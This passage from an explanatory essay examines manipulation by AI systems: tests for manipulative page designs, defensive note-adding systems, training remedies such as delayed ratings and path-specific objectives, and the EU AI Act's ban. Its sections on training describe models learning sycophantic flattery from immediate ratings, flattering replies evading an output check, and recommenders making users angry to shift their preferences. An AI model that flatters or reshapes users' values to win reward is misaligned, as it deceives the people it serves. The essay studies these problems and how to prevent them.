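The charity could also replace the content of both designs with placeholder text, show them to paid volunteers, and have them choose between a button to continue and a button to close the page. If the new design still got more people to continue, the reason couldn't be that its terms were clearer or that people misread them, because there would be no terms. This is the best of the four tests for detecting the eye-catching feature.

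However, volunteers with nothing to read may rely on colours more than real donors do, just as people in the altered-photograph experiments had little else to go on. An effect that remains without the content isn't necessarily bad, either, since larger type might help people find the button on any page. If the gain disappears, the charity will know that the words matter, but not whether people understood them.

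Finally, it could measure regret by asking donors who signed up without the summary, six months later, what they thought they were agreeing to and whether they would do it again. Suppose that 32 of 400 donors who used the old page regret signing up, compared with 140 of 520 who used the new one. Some people would regret signing up whichever page they used, for example because they have since lost a job, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference.

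Regret among donors gives an operator good reason to investigate the page, but a lack of regret is weaker evidence and doesn't rule out manipulation. Some donors never check their bank statements, and others talk themselves into approving of what they did. A strong enough influence might even change people's values so that they are glad of it afterwards.

The table shows what each test would probably find.

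| Test | Clearer terms | Misread monthly gift | Eye-catching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and time | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Depends on whether donors really want to give |
| Disclosure of the search | Gain probably remains | Gain may remain | Unclear |
| Placeholder text | No gain | No gain | Gain remains |
| Later regret | Little | A lot | Depends on the donors |

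Which test matters most depends on one's view of manipulation. Tarsney's view gives most weight to the test of full information. Disclosure matters most if manipulation is hidden influence, and the test with placeholder text matters most if manipulation bypasses deliberation. Donors' regret can reveal the mistakes that concern Noggle, but only if the donors notice them. None of the tests shows what the staff intended or whether they cared about giving reasons.

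The charity should use these tests to check the winning page, not as new scores to maximise. If it chose from thousands of pages by counting confirmed sign-ups, it might pick one that attracted people who don't read summaries.

### Watching AI-generated messages

A single donation page is easy to test, but a language model can write a different message for every reader. Tarsney estimates that comparing the choices people make with those they would make if informed would take thousands of hours for a single model. Companies can also cheaply retrain a model for marketing or politics, and each new version would need its own evaluation.

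Tarsney therefore proposes defensive systems, AI programs that check what other AI systems write and add missing context. Developers could train one by rewarding notes that move people's beliefs towards the conclusions they reach after a long investigation. This wouldn't require a theory of why the original message misled anyone. For example, a defensive system might add "This gift recurs every month" to the charity's page without any information about how the layout distracts people.

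But more information may do little when people press a button without much thought. And if developers trained the notes on users' immediate ratings, the defensive system could learn to flatter. Tarsney suggests having evaluators investigate a statement for themselves before they rate the note. If the law required such notes, he would also want strong assurance that they were politically neutral, for example through feedback from a random sample of the population.

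His other proposal is "extreme transparency", which would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output. The prompt would expose a campaign that asked for misleading messages. It would reveal much less if the campaign used an innocent prompt with a model rewarded in training for changing people's opinions, so a rule aimed at unexplained influence should also require disclosure of what the training rewarded. The model version would be more useful than the prompt in such cases, because investigators could find that one version regularly misleads people even if none of its messages looks suspicious.

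Enforcement would be difficult. Tarsney notes that developers may be unable to embed this much information in a few sentences of text. Companies that run models for others could keep records instead, but nobody could count on people who run a model on their own computers to do the same.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also try to prevent the problem during training. The simplest change is to collect ratings later, when people know more. In the business-advice example, users could rate the chatbot's advice after following it for three months, when flattery would have lost much of its appeal. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, offer a quicker version in which evaluators see a simulation of the consequences before rating the advice. They found models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones. The simulation has to be reasonably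 accurate, though, and some consequences take years to appear.

Another option is to limit which outputs can be selected, as the second health service did when its nurse checked every message. Even an imperfect check helps, but heavy training can undo the benefit. In the business-advice example, the heaviest training, with β at 0.05, made 61% of replies flattering and bad. If a check had first removed nine in ten of those replies and left the others alone, the same training would have produced only about 13%. But if the developer then trained harder by lowering β to 0.03, the share would rise to 69%, because training would favour the few flattering replies that the check had missed. The check therefore has to become stricter as the training becomes heavier.

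Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no credit for results it achieves by changing something delicate, such as a user's preferences. Suppose that Leo would now rate a good music video 8 out of 10 and an angry political one 2. After a month of angry videos he would rate them 9. A recommender that maximises his ratings at the end of the month has a reason to make him angry, since 9 beats 8. Under the proposal it would instead maximise

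E[R(a, S(a₀))],

where a is what the system does, R is the reward, and S(a₀) is the state Leo would have been in if the system had followed some harmless default, a₀. That Leo would give the angry videos a 2, so the recommender would do better with music.

This fits the idea that manipulation depends on what a system has an incentive to do, and it removes the incentive without anyone having to know how angry videos change people. But someone has to decide which changes are off limits. If the charity's program got no credit for changing visitors' beliefs, it would have no incentive to make the terms clearer. A system can also change people by accident, without any incentive to do so.

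In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues formally model a person whose reward function can change in response to what a system does, and ask which of the person's preferences should count. Judging everything by Leo's original preferences protects him from the angry videos but gives the system no reason to introduce him to opera, which he might come to love. Judging by his final preferences rewards any change he ends up approving of, including the anger. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the goal and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Having the system plan over a shorter period can only partly help.

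If developers delay ratings, people have time to discover the truth, but rewarding a system over a longer period also gives it more reason to change what those people value. One compromise is to wait for the consequences but give the system no credit for changes in people's values.

### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, in their text of February 2025, divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

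- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

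The Act has changed since then. An amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation still applies. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

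The European Commission interprets "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, so the prohibition doesn't require intention. The Commission explicitly includes systems that learn to manipulate because their training rewards it, for example through learning from human feedback. This is close to Pepp and colleagues' functional view. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm, so the provider's carelessness matters too.

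The law also doesn't require a *known* technique. The system must use a technique of one of the three kinds, but the law doesn't list every technique that counts. Zhong (2024), in *Regulating AI*, identifies three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from research in psychology and behavioural economics. Such a list may help regulators recognise common cases, but regulators who treated it as complete would miss the same influences that the benchmarks miss. The Commission's description of subliminal techniques includes influence that people are unaware of or whose workings they don't know. Following the Act's preamble, it also covers influence that people are aware of but can't resist, so the ban is broader than the hidden-influence view.

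Regulators must show a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The Commission warns that an AI system's opacity may affect the conclusion about this link, but does not say in which direction. A randomised test, together with the comparison to informed choices, could establish much of the link even if nobody knows how the technique works.

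Assuming the charity's optimiser counts as an AI system, harm would probably be the deciding condition. The misread page could be deceptive, since having the effect of misleading people is enough. But ten dollars a month is not a significant harm to most people, especially if they can get it back. The answer might change if the page drew thousands of poor pensioners into payments they couldn't afford, because the Commission considers the scale of the harm, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the victims are. Because fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

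The law thus relies mainly on a target-based view of manipulation and adds a requirement of serious harm. A page that tricks people out of small sums may well be manipulative by Noggle's or Tarsney's standard and still fall outside the ban, though consumer law may cover it.

### Sunstein's right and the companies' rules

In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. He understands manipulation as a kind of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he warned that a general legal right could be vague and too broad. He suggested that lawmakers begin by banning particular practices, arguing that some manipulators are in effect thieves.

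That approach could protect the charity's donors where the EU's ban would not, because, like a law against theft, it would cover small losses. Lawmakers can also apply it to tactics that people don't yet recognise, by defining a practice by its result. A rule against recurring charges that most customers don't know they have accepted would apply to the misread gift, whichever part of the layout misled people. The eye-catching feature would be harder to prohibit in this way, because donors who knew what they were giving were not tricked out of anything.

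Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency. It may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. The rule against bypassing rational agency depends on what happens to the target's reasoning, while the disclosure test is closer to the hidden-influence view. A model can apply that test only to influences it can recognise, so a phrase that training favoured for unknown reasons could pass.

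The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. This is closest to an intention view. Flattery learned from users' thumbs-ups may not serve any agenda, so this rule may not cover it, but the Model Spec has a separate rule against sycophancy. Both companies' rules describe how a model should behave in conversation. People who hold the indifference view would also want rules for the developers who decide what training rewards.
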